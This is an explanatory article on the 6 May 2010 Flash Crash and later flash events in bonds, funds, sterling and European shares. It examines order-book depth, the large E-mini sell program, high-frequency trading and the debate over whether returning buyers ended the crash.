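# What limited the damage in the 2010 Flash Crash and later market flash events

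## How electronic markets trade and what a flash event is

A flash event is a very large price move, up or down, that happens within minutes or seconds and mostly reverses soon after, without news to explain it. The best-known case, the Flash Crash, hit US shares and share-index futures on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. Similar moves and reversals hit US government bonds in 2014, exchange-traded funds in 2015, the pound in 2016 and European shares in 2022. Some people who traded at the wrong moment lost heavily, but none of these events caused a large bank to fail. Observers disagree about why the damage stayed so small. Some credit buyers who returned, while others credit trading pauses, firms that switched off their own programs or exchanges that cancelled the worst trades. Some attribute much of it to luck. All of these explanations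 depend on how prices are set on an electronic exchange.

### The order book

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), ranked by price. A limit order names the worst price its owner will accept and waits in the book until somebody meets that price. A market order names no price, and the exchange fills it at once against the best offers in the book. On the trading platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the order with the better price trades first, and if two orders have the same price, the earlier one trades first, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

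The table shows how a market order to sell 1,500 shares executes against two versions of the order book. The best bid is $100.00 in both, but the thin book has a quarter as many bids at every price.

| Bid price | Full book: shares wanted | Full book: shares sold | Thin book: shares wanted | Thin book: shares sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100.00 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| $99.90 | 300 | 300 | 75 | 75 |
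| $99.80 | 500 | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| $99.50 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| $99.00 | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| $95.00 | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

In the full book, the last share sells at $99.50, a fall of 0.5%, and the seller receives about $99.75 per share on average. In the thin book, the same order pushes the price down to $95.00, even though there is no new information about the company. With three quarters of the bids gone, the fall is ten times as large because the bids are further apart at lower prices.

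Market depth is the quantity waiting in the order book at or near the current price. Liquidity is the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, which traders pay to trade immediately.

The 2010 crash was a real example of a thin book. It began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:45:27 p.m., several traders together sold 1,100 contracts and the price dropped 12.75 points in half a second, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). That report is by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The E-mini moves in steps of a quarter point, so those sales took the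 price down 51 steps, in a market where the spread is normally one. A second later, buyers had orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts. That was less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day, according to the regulators' final report, as quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues.

Stop-loss orders make a thin book more dangerous. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and in its common form it then becomes a market order. Suppose another investor has left a stop-loss order for 600 shares at $96. The price never falls that far in the full book, but in the thin book the trades at $95 trigger the order. The remaining bids at $95 take 500 shares, and the last 100 go to the next bid below. On 6 May 2010 that was sometimes a stub quote, which is a quote at an absurd price, such as one cent, that a market maker posts only to meet a duty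 to quote. The SEC's investor guide *Types of Orders* warns that a market order guarantees that the trade will happen but does not guarantee its price.

### Who keeps the book full

Much of the depth in a book comes from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. A market maker who bids $99.99 and asks $100.01 makes two cents on each share bought and resold at those prices. If the price drops a dollar before a share is resold, the loss on that share cancels the profit on fifty others. Market makers therefore keep their holdings small, and when prices start to jump they have good reason to widen their spread or leave the market.

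High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often, within fractions of a second, and rarely hold a position for long. Many do the work of market makers, although the label covers other business too. Angel (2014) points out in *When Finance Meets Physics* that much high-frequency trading uses old and fairly simple strategies, such as arbitrage and reacting to news, that are profitable only for the firm that acts first. No trader in the E-mini is obliged to quote prices, but CFTC and SEC staff found that six accounts made up about half of all transaction sides (each trade has two, a buyer's and a seller's) in the first minutes of the half-hour around the crash.

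Such firms can absorb only a limited amount of selling. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, which included the crash, the accounts they classed as intermediaries never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. On 6 May, a single fund company set out to sell 75,000. In a model that Huang and Wang published in 2008, market makers keep less capacity than a rare, very large sale would need, because being in the market all the time costs money. Once that capacity runs out, the seller can find more buyers only at a much lower price, so the market can crash without any bad news.

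The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel the regulators asked to review the events of 2010, thought the problem came from the structure of modern markets. Competition between exchanges had nearly eliminated the old rules that required market makers to quote prices, and the committee warned that order books could empty quickly even on days without extraordinary events.

### Why futures, funds and shares move together

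The E-mini, the funds that hold the shares in the S&P 500, and the shares themselves all derive their value from the same companies, so their prices should move together. When the prices drift apart, traders can profit by buying the cheaper one, selling the more expensive one and waiting for the gap to close, which is called cross-market arbitrage. If the E-mini drops 1% while the shares stay flat, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini, which supports its price, and sell the funds or the shares, which lowers theirs, until both markets have shared the fall. This normally helps investors get a fair price in either market, but in a crash it means that selling futures in Chicago pushes down share prices in New Jersey, where the share exchanges keep their computers.

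The transfer takes very little time. Angel puts the distance between the two centres at about 730 miles, which light covers in just under four milliseconds, and specialist firms have built chains of microwave towers that carry signals almost as fast. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that on 6 May arbitrageurs moved from the first market to other venues, and disruption was widespread within minutes. CFTC and SEC staff thought the rebound might also have passed from one market to the next.

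### What counts as a flash event

Definitions of a flash event differ a little in wording. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published the main official study of the 2016 fall in the pound, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017). The study, written by central bankers, describes a flash event as a fast, exceptionally large V-shaped price move, or an upside-down V, that news cannot fully explain. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) describes it as a sharp, short-lived move that vastly exceeds any perceived change in economic fundamentals.

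The condition about news excludes some large price swings. In January 2015 the Swiss franc rose by about 41% against the euro in 20 minutes and gave back more than 60% of the move in the next 20. This swing doesn't count as a flash event, though it looks like one on a chart, because the Swiss central bank had just announced that it would stop holding the franc down, which gave traders good reason to reprice it.

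"Very large" depends on the market. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond fell 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and rebounded, all between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, a large move for this market. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was an upward flash event. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points. In *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC found only three days since 1998 with a larger swing, each driven by a major policy announcement. The only notable news that morning was a mildly disappointing retail sales figure, published an hour before the spike.

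Flash events also differ in how badly trading breaks down and how fast they unfold. Traders could buy and sell Treasuries continuously throughout those 12 minutes at fairly tight spreads, although the order book was unusually shallow. In the sterling event, bids ran out completely for moments at a time on several platforms. The New York Fed's slides *Anatomy of flash events* compare a dollar-yen event, whose first phase lasted six minutes, with the sterling event, whose first phase lasted 15 seconds.

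Flash events mostly reverse because a move that did not reverse would be called something else. A run of flash events that did little harm is therefore weak evidence that fast crashes in general do little harm. BIS staff raise the possibility of a flash event that fails to correct and leaves a market stuck at a price with no basis in fundamentals.

### Three kinds of damage

"Damage" can mean how far prices fall, how much money people lose by trading at bad prices, or how far those losses spread to other firms and the wider economy. A flash event can be severe by one of these measures and mild by another.

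On 6 May 2010, about 14% of US-listed securities fell by 10% or more from their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent. But according to the trade publication FOW, in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of the 2:40 price. Sellers of the remaining shares, which could number up to 40 million, may have lost a great deal. Each of those losses was a gain for the buyer, and an investor who held on through the afternoon lost almost nothing.

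Losses spread when someone cannot pay. Futures traders settle their gains and losses each day through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and must cover the payments if a member defaults. The CME's clearing house collected and paid out about $4.1 billion for 6 May, and CFTC and SEC staff found that every payment arrived on time. A firm can also get into serious trouble without a market-wide crash. In August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, a US broker, $440 million and nearly destroyed it.

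A safeguard may therefore limit one kind of damage but not another. Cancelling a trade made at one cent reverses the seller's loss, but it comes hours too late to slow the fall in prices. A pause in trading may stop the fall without reversing the losses of everyone who had already sold.

### Tight coupling

The third kind of damage worries students of industrial accidents most. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its parts connect so directly that a failure passes from one to the next before anyone can step in. A chemical plant is tightly coupled if each reaction feeds straight into the next, whereas a factory with stock piled up between its machines is loosely coupled, because one machine can stop for an hour while the rest carry on. Perrow argued that if a tightly coupled system is also too complex for its operators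 to foresee how its parts will interact, serious accidents will happen sooner or later, however careful the operators are. Electronic markets fit this description fairly well. CFTC and SEC staff, who were not writing about Perrow, called the links between related markets "extremely tight", and people cannot intervene within four milliseconds.

A flash event doesn't require programs that have goals or understand markets. A stop-loss order simply triggers a sale when the price falls to a set level. The program behind the 75,000-contract sale in 2010 was more complex, but it was set only to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster when frightened traders pushed the volume up.

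### The events in brief

The flash event in sterling is one of five that recur in the debate over what limited the damage. Trading pauses applied only to sterling futures on the CME. BIS staff note that the two main platforms for trading the currency itself had no circuit breakers. The pound therefore kept falling on those platforms while futures trading was paused.

| Date | Market | Size of move | Duration | Trading pause? | Trades cancelled? |
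| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 May 2010 | US shares and index futures | E-mini down about 5% in five minutes; some shares down to one cent | 36 minutes | Yes: five seconds in the E-mini | Yes, more than 20,000 |
| 15 October 2014 | US Treasury bonds and futures | Ten-year yield down 16 basis points, then back | 12 minutes | No | None reported |
| 24 August 2015 | US shares and exchange-traded funds | Some funds down more than 30% | Mostly the first hour of trading | Yes, in many single shares and funds | No mass cancellation |
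| 7 October 2016 | Pound against US dollar | Down about 9% | Under a minute to the low; mostly reversed within ten minutes | Yes, in futures only | Some, mostly by private agreement |
| 2 May 2022 | Nordic and other European shares | Stockholm's main index down about 8% | Minutes | No market-wide halt | No mass cancellation |

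## What happened on 6 May 2010

Share prices were falling on 6 May 2010 well before anything unusual happened in the E-mini. The day began with bad news about the European debt crisis, and the price of insurance against a Greek default rose. At about 1 p.m. Eastern time the euro began to drop sharply against the dollar and the yen. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%. The VIX, a measure of how much options traders expect the S&P 500 to move, had risen 22.5% since the opening. These figures come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the final report by CFTC and SEC staff.

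The order book had thinned as well. Early that morning, bids in the E-mini were worth nearly $6 billion, but by 2:30 p.m. only $2.65 billion remained. SPY, the most active fund that tracks the S&P 500, had lost about 20% of its bids. A large seller of futures would therefore have to accept bids much further down the book than early that morning.

| Time (Eastern) | Futures | Shares and funds |
| --- | --- | --- |
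| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts | Prices drift down |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | E-mini falls about 3% | SPY falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | E-mini falls another 1.7%, to its low of 1,056 points | Around this time many market makers' programs stop |
| 2:45:28 | Five-second pause begins | Trading continues |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise | SPY turns upward soon after the E-mini |
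| 2:46 to 2:50 | E-mini recovers | Accenture falls from $39.98 to one cent and returns to $39.51 |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes | Some sellers are still hitting stub quotes |
| About 3:00 | E-mini still recovering | Most securities are back at normal prices |
| 3:08 | E-mini is close to its level before the drop | |

### The sell program

The company that started selling at 2:32 wanted protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Its 75,000 contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Regulators did not name it in their report, but officials told the New York Times that it was Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Overland Park, Kansas. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the seller had a $75 billion portfolio, so the sale hedged only a small part of it.

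A seller of this size can ask an intermediary to find buyers for the whole block, have its own staff enter orders by hand, or let a program place them. Waddell & Reed chose a program from Barclays Capital and picked the settings itself, including the 9% volume target with no limit on price or time. It had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

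Pacing a sale by volume is common and usually makes sense, because heavy trading tends to mean that many people want to buy. But volume also rises when the same contracts trade repeatedly without reaching anyone who wants to keep them. Suppose the market trades 20,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 1,800. If high-frequency traders add another 20,000 by passing contracts among themselves, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived.

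The program's own sales can feed this loop. Suppose the rest of the market trades V contracts a minute, and high-frequency traders resell each contract they get from the program k times within the minute. If the program sold S contracts in the last minute, it will sell 0.09 × (V + (1 + k) × S) in the next. With no reselling, its sales settle at just under 10% of V. With five resales per contract, they settle at almost 20%. With eleven or more, each minute's sales exceed the last until the order runs out. Real traders did not resell at a constant rate, but the calculation shows how a modest-looking setting can lead to very fast selling.

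Kirilenko and colleagues found that trading volume per minute during the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. At the earlier volumes, a program with the same 9% setting would have needed about two and a half hours to finish.

### Thirteen minutes down

At first the market absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders bought many of the early contracts and built up a combined position of about 3,300. As a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts in either direction, so they were close to their limit. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the program for the remaining buyers. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those four minutes, a third of all volume, and that added volume sped up the program.

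Too few traders wanted to hold the contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers, who were cutting their holdings for the day, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 sold by Waddell & Reed's program. Fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000, even though that was roughly ten times what they had bought in the same minutes of the previous three days. Other traders had to buy the remaining 30,000. Intermediaries could take only a few thousand, and most of the rest must have gone to traders such as arbitrageurs, whose matching sales spread the fall to the share market. SPY dropped about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, the same as the E-mini.

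The worst seconds came just after 2:45. High-frequency traders bought contracts and resold them almost at once, largely to other high-frequency traders who did not want to keep them either. CFTC and SEC staff called this a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, yet their combined holding grew by only about 200. Volume was high, but the bids near the current price had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The E-mini lost another 1.7%, mostly in the half-second drop of 12.75 points described earlier.

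High-frequency traders can also speed up a fall less visibly. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues showed that these firms are much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts at a price just before the price moves. When only a few bids remain at one price, a fast firm sells to those bidders and then places its own orders at the next price down. In a calm market, this makes the next small price change happen a few milliseconds sooner but doesn't push prices in a lasting direction. When the market is already falling, each step down comes sooner, and slower traders who wanted to sell at the old price no longer can.

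By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and almost no bids were left in the order book. At that moment an automatic CME rule stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4%, back to about its 2:32 level.

Waddell & Reed's program was still selling during most of this rebound. It had about 40,000 contracts left at the time of the pause, more than half of the order, and it finished at about 2:51. It therefore sold nearly three times as many contracts per minute while prices were rising as it had while they were falling. So the program running out of contracts to sell is not what ended the crash, and its pace alone can't explain the direction of prices.

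The Dow fell more than 600 points in a few minutes. The better-known figure of about 1,000 points includes losses from earlier in the day.

### The second crisis, in single shares and funds

The strangest prices of the day appeared in individual shares and exchange-traded funds, after the E-mini had already started to recover. CFTC and SEC staff treat them as a second liquidity crisis, separate from the one in the E-mini.

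At about 2:45 p.m., the sudden fall in the indexes caused many firms' market-making programs to stop automatically. Staff then had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real and whether it was safe to keep trading. Some firms resumed with wider spreads or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market completely. Others traded by hand, but because volume had risen nearly tenfold, they could keep up with only some of their usual securities.

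More sell orders were arriving at the exchanges at the same time. Dealers called internalizers normally fill many small investors' orders themselves, but that afternoon many of them sent most or all of these orders to the exchanges. The falling prices also triggered small investors' stop-loss orders. High-frequency traders in shares, like most other participants, were net sellers while the broad market fell. Some exchanges also slowed trading in certain shares while others traded them as usual.

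In some securities the real bids ran out, leaving only stub quotes, some of which the exchanges had posted on market makers' behalf. Market orders to sell then executed at the stub quote of one cent. There were also stub quotes to sell, so a market order to buy could execute at $100,000 if no real offers were left.

Some share prices moved sharply although nothing had happened to the companies. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, fell to one cent within three minutes and was back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to an account quoted in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). A share of Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, fell by about a third to a low of $39.37, a large drop for such a steady business but still far above a stub quote.

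Exchange-traded funds fared worse than shares, making up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more, CFTC and SEC staff reported in May 2010. Most of the severe falls in funds came after the sharp drop in the broad market, and funds that held bonds mostly escaped. One possible reason is that market makers in a fund normally protect themselves by trading the shares the fund holds, which they can't do safely when they don't trust the prices of those shares. Another is that small investors had left many stop-loss orders in funds. The staff planned to investigate both explanations but had not yet tested them.

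CFTC and SEC staff found that short sales, in which the seller borrows shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% over the next five minutes. Most of the sales at absurd prices therefore did not come from frightened shareholders. A short sale at one cent is pointless, because the price has almost no room left to fall. Many of these orders probably came from programs, or from people who sent market orders without knowing how empty the book was.

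Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades began as small investors' orders. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel them all. The main indexes closed about 3% down, a large but not historic fall.

### The dispute over causes

People first suspected a typing error (a "fat finger"), hackers or terrorists. In the first two weeks, CFTC and SEC staff found no evidence for any of these, though they could not completely rule them out. Their final report that September attributed the crash to a very large sale, executed with no limit on price or time, in a market where traders were nervous and bids were already scarce. Most later work starts from this explanation.

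CME Group objected the next day that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It called the orders a legitimate hedge and said market sentiment had been clear well before they were placed. CME had an interest in the matter because regulators were deciding how much to blame its market, but its figures are correct.

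These percentages are a poor measure of the program's importance. The program was set to sell 9% of volume, so its share would have been about 9% even in a market on the edge of collapse. The volume also included all the hot potato trading. A better comparison is with the other traders who were changing their holdings for the day. Up to the low, the program made up more than two fifths of the net selling by fundamental sellers, and the 35,000 contracts it sold exceeded the 30,000-contract gap between those sellers and fundamental buyers. The program therefore mattered much more than the 1.3% figure suggests, but this doesn't prove that the crash would not have happened without it, because some of the buyers came only because prices had fallen.

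CME Group also blamed the share exchanges for the damage in single shares. In May 2010 it said that futures markets had "functioned properly" and urged the share exchanges to adopt pauses like its own, to prevent "waterfall" declines such as those in 3M, Procter & Gamble and Accenture. No E-mini contract traded at one cent, but it's hard to say the E-mini market functioned properly when it lost 99% of its bids in a day.

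Others blamed the high-frequency traders. Themis Trading, a brokerage that has long criticised such firms, argued that the order was not the problem and that the hot potato volume drove the program to finish in 20 minutes. Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, partly agrees in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He describes firms that softened the fall at first by buying, made it worse when they sold their holdings, and probably increased the program's effect on prices by inflating the volume it followed. On this account, the program and the high-frequency traders each made the other more harmful, and there is little point in asking which was the real cause.

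Kirilenko, Kyle and their colleagues concluded in 2014 that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues compared these firms' second-by-second trading during the crash with the three days before and found that the pattern had not changed. Ordinary market makers did change their behaviour. If this is right, the high-frequency firms followed their usual strategies, which worked on a normal day but did harm when one seller was this large and buyers were this scarce.

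Nanex, a company that sells market data, also disputed the official account, claiming that the large seller never sent orders that would trade immediately. If so, the program only placed offers in the book and waited for buyers, and it could hardly have pushed through the bids below. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who obtained data from Waddell & Reed itself, found that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. The market orders contradict Nanex's claim. The program was still less crude than many retellings suggest, because much of its selling did wait for a buyer.

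In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. They alleged that he had repeatedly placed large offers to sell E-mini contracts a little above the current price, with no intention of letting them trade, to make the order book look full of sellers. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, but the plea left open how much his orders had contributed to the crash.

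Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin had tested this before the plea, using every change in the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini book, recorded to the millisecond. They found that offers to sell piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, as Sarao's method would produce. Across a variety of days, they found little or no relationship between such distant imbalances and later price changes, and where there was a faint one, the effect was tiny. In their simulation, a large sale under that afternoon's market conditions could produce a flash crash without any spoofing. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause and that the official explanation fits the data.

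They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled a record number of messages. Markets were also tense that day, and the E-mini followed a similar path between 2:15 and 3:15, but without the sudden plunge and rebound. Nervousness and heavy message traffic were therefore not enough to cause a crash by themselves, which makes the sell program look more important.

The case against the spoofing theory has one gap that market data can't close, because nobody outside the trading firms knows what information their programs used. If some programs were built to withdraw from the market in response to sell orders far above the market price, Sarao's orders could have helped to cause the loss of liquidity without affecting the average relationship between distant orders and prices. The role of delayed price reports is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that some reported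 trades in SPY became increasingly out of date at about the time the crash began, but they could not tell whether the delay drove traders away or simply resulted from the rush of trading.

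## The view that returning buyers ended the crash

One explanation of why the damage stayed small is that the chance to profit drew buyers back and ended the crash. The E-mini traded at 1,056 points at its low on 6 May 2010 and at 1,123.75 at 3:06 p.m. Each point is worth $50, so anyone who bought a contract at the low and sold it about 20 minutes later made nearly $3,400 on a deposit of about $5,600. On this view, a contract whose price falls without news is a bargain, and investment funds and arbitrage firms can buy it and wait. They need more time than high-frequency traders to notice the fall and decide what to do, and the price goes back up as they start buying. Nobody has to tell them to buy, because they stand to gain more the further the price falls.

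If returning buyers ended the crash, markets largely recover on their own, and pauses and cancelled trades matter much less. Kirilenko and colleagues, the researchers with the best data, partly agree. They wrote in 2014 that prices recovered "as liquidity rushed into the market attracted by lower prices", and that such events probably do little harm to how markets allocate resources and risks. But they didn't think buyers alone were enough, and in a later article for LSE Business Review they called for mechanisms to prevent future crashes.

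### Why a price overshoots and comes back

In the theory set out in *Liquidity and Market Structure* (Grossman and Miller, 1988), sellers arrive before the people who will eventually buy. A seller can wait for a buyer and risk a lower price, or sell at once to a market maker. The market maker carries the risk until the buyer arrives, and so pays less than the asset will probably fetch later. The price dips when the seller arrives and recovers when the buyer does, even if nobody has changed their mind about what the asset is worth.

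A simplified formula shows what the size of the dip depends on:

discount = k × Q / M

The price dips by kQ/M, where Q is the number of contracts sold, M is the number of market makers who share them, and k is the extra discount each market maker wants for every additional contract held. Suppose there are 200 market makers and k is 0.001%. A sale of 2,000 contracts leaves each of them with ten, and the price dips by 0.01%. A sale of 75,000 leaves each with 375, and the price dips by almost 0.4%. But k rises when prices start to jump, because each contract becomes riskier to hold. If k increases tenfold, the sale of 75,000 contracts lowers the price by nearly 4%.

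More market makers would make the dip smaller, but their staff, computers and capital cost about the same whether trading is busy or quiet, so ordinary business has to cover those costs. Grossman and Miller assume that in the long run the number of market makers adjusts until supply meets demand. A firm able to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts would leave most of that capacity unused on almost every day.

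In Huang and Wang's crash model, the market can crash even when there is a willing buyer for everyone who has to sell, because some of those buyers are absent when the sellers arrive. In a companion paper, *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (2008), Huang and Wang argue that competition doesn't solve the problem, because market forces fail to produce an efficient supply of liquidity. This weakens the case for leaving crashes to the market, since buyers may well come back every time, but there could still be too few of them present when a crash starts.

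Once market makers hold as many contracts as they are willing to, the size of the fall depends on how much profit outside buyers require. For example, a fund that could buy 500 contracts might want an expected profit of at least $500,000 to justify the trouble and risk. That is $1,000 per contract, or 20 index points, so the fund waits until the E-mini is almost 2% below what it thinks the contract is worth. Other funds want more. The price keeps falling until enough funds step in to buy what the sellers are offering, and it rises again as the selling eases or more buyers arrive.

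In Pierre-Olivier Weill's 2007 model, as Kirilenko and colleagues summarise it, outside investors suddenly want to hold less of an asset and its price drops sharply. Intermediaries start buying only after the drop, when they expect the selling to ease. They build up a position while the price rises and sell it just as the price returns to its starting level.

### Who bought and who sold

Kirilenko and colleagues could compare these models with individual accounts' trades by using confidential records that the CME supplies to the CFTC. The records cover every regular trade in the main E-mini contract during stock-market hours from 3 to 6 May 2010. For each trade, they list the two accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and which order had been waiting in the book.

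The researchers used trading behaviour to classify the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, keep its holdings small from minute to minute, and have an end-of-day net position that averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume. They classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers.

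The remaining accounts were classed by their trading on 6 May itself. Small traders traded fewer than ten contracts. Fundamental buyers ended the day with net purchases of at least 15% of their own trading volume, and fundamental sellers with net sales of at least 15%. All others were opportunistic traders. For example, a firm that bought 600 contracts and sold 400 had net purchases of 200 on a volume of 1,000, or 20%, so it would be a fundamental buyer. If it had bought 550 and sold 450, its net purchases would have been only 10% of its volume, and it would be opportunistic.

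The table gives net purchases (+) and net sales (−) in contracts. The fall runs from 2:32:00 to 2:45:28 p.m., and the recovery from 2:45:33 to 3:08:00. The last two columns are averages for the same minutes on the three previous days.

| Class | Accounts on 6 May | Fall | Recovery | Usual, minutes of the fall | Usual, minutes of the recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | +1,368 | −2,477 | +45 | −503 |
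| Market makers | 179 | +1,205 | −1,566 | −156 | −1 |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | +49,665 | +110,369 | +4,894 | +8,783 |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | −83,599 | −110,177 | −5,310 | −10,573 |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | +31,446 | +3,909 | +503 | +2,218 |
| Small traders | 6,880 | −85 | −58 | +24 | +76 |

While prices fell, fundamental sellers sold 33,934 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders took 31,446 of these, or 93%. The 195 intermediary accounts together took only 2,573, which fits the theory that intermediaries have little capacity to hold contracts.

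The gap between fundamental selling and buying disappeared during the recovery. Fundamental sellers sold another 110,177 contracts, and fundamental buyers bought slightly more, 110,369. Waddell & Reed's program accounted for about 40,000 of the sales, so other fundamental sellers must have sold about 70,000. The intermediaries were now selling too, by 4,043 contracts net, and Kirilenko and colleagues noted in their 2010 draft that about half of the market makers closed their positions and left. The firms that normally supply much of the bidding were therefore cutting their holdings as the E-mini recovered, so they weren't the ones pushing the price up.

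The timing of the intermediaries' trades in this crash did not match Weill's model. They bought a little as prices fell and sold as prices rose, whereas in the model they wait for the low and then buy. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of market, since investors in Weill's model can trade with each other only through intermediaries, while anyone can post a bid in the E-mini. The opportunistic traders were closer to the model. They bought heavily at the start of the recovery and sold some of those contracts towards the end, though they had also bought as prices fell.

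Other researchers can't easily check any of this because the CFTC ended academic access to the records after the first results came out. Kirilenko and colleagues say independent validation is unlikely.

### What turned the price

The recovery lasted longer than the fall, so the totals need converting to rates before the two can be compared.

| Net contracts per minute | Fall | Recovery | Change |
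| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold by fundamental sellers | 6,208 | 4,908 | −1,300 |
| Bought by fundamental buyers | 3,688 | 4,916 | +1,228 |
| Gap | 2,520 | about 0 | |

On these averages, faster buying closed about half of the gap and slower selling closed the rest. This seems to weaken the view that buyers ended the crash, because it suggests that selling subsided on its own.

A change in buying must have turned the price, because selling was still heavy around the low. Fundamental sellers were then selling between 10,000 and 20,000 contracts a minute, two to three times their average during the fall. Waddell & Reed's program alone sold about 7,000 a minute after the pause, while the price was already rising. Selling must have slowed mostly in the later part of the recovery, so the slowdown helps explain why the E-mini recovered fully but not why it began to recover.

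Early in the recovery, fundamental buyers still took only some of the contracts on offer, and opportunistic traders again took the rest. The balance of 110,177 against 110,369 is for the whole 22 minutes, so it doesn't show when buying overtook selling. In the first minutes, the price rose even though fundamental traders as a group were still selling more than they bought.

Equal buying and selling wouldn't make a price rise, because every contract sold has a buyer, even during a crash. The price rises when buyers are less willing to wait than sellers, and falls when the reverse is true. Kirilenko and colleagues report that a few seconds after the pause, fundamental buyers and opportunistic traders were buying at the prices sellers had posted in the order book, instead of posting bids and waiting. A large seller can keep selling in such a market without pushing the price down, as long as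 buyers accept its offers.

Orders for the whole day fit this view. Kirilenko and colleagues found that 45% of fundamental buyers' completed orders on 6 May traded entirely by waiting in the order book, down from 53% on the three previous days. Among fundamental sellers, the share rose from 52% to 59%. Buyers had become more impatient and sellers less so, but the figures don't show how much of the change happened during the recovery.

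The evidence that buyers turned the price is therefore fairly strong, but it is much harder to say why they did so at that moment. Fundamental buyers had already bought nearly 50,000 contracts before the pause, but the buying became strong enough to lift the price only afterward. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price wavered for about five seconds before it began to climb at 2:45:38, ten seconds after the pause had started.

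The buyers may have come because the pause stopped the plunge and gave them time to place orders, or a 5% discount might have drawn them in anyway and turned the price a few seconds later. The flows would look the same in both cases. Kirilenko and colleagues split their totals at the pause, which is also almost exactly the low, and their minute-by-minute chart is too coarse to show the effect of a five-second pause. Only events in which prices turned without a pause can distinguish between the two explanations.

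A slow trader, such as a fund, is also unlikely to have noticed the crash, ruled out bad news and agreed to buy within ten seconds. The first buyers were probably people already watching the market, or programs set to buy at a low enough price. Slower investors are more likely to have bought during the next 20 minutes, when somebody had to take more than 100,000 contracts from fundamental sellers.

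### Who the buyers were

Accounts were classified as "fundamental buyers" by their net trading over the whole day, regardless of what they already held, so the label doesn't establish that an investor had worked out what the index was worth and seen that it was cheap. A trader who had bet on a fall the week before and was now buying back contracts to take the profit would count as a fundamental buyer, and so would an arbitrage firm that bought futures, sold shares against them and kept both positions overnight. A fund that bought at the low and sold everything before the close would count as opportunistic, though it had done just as much to stop the fall. The classes also don't separate people from programs.

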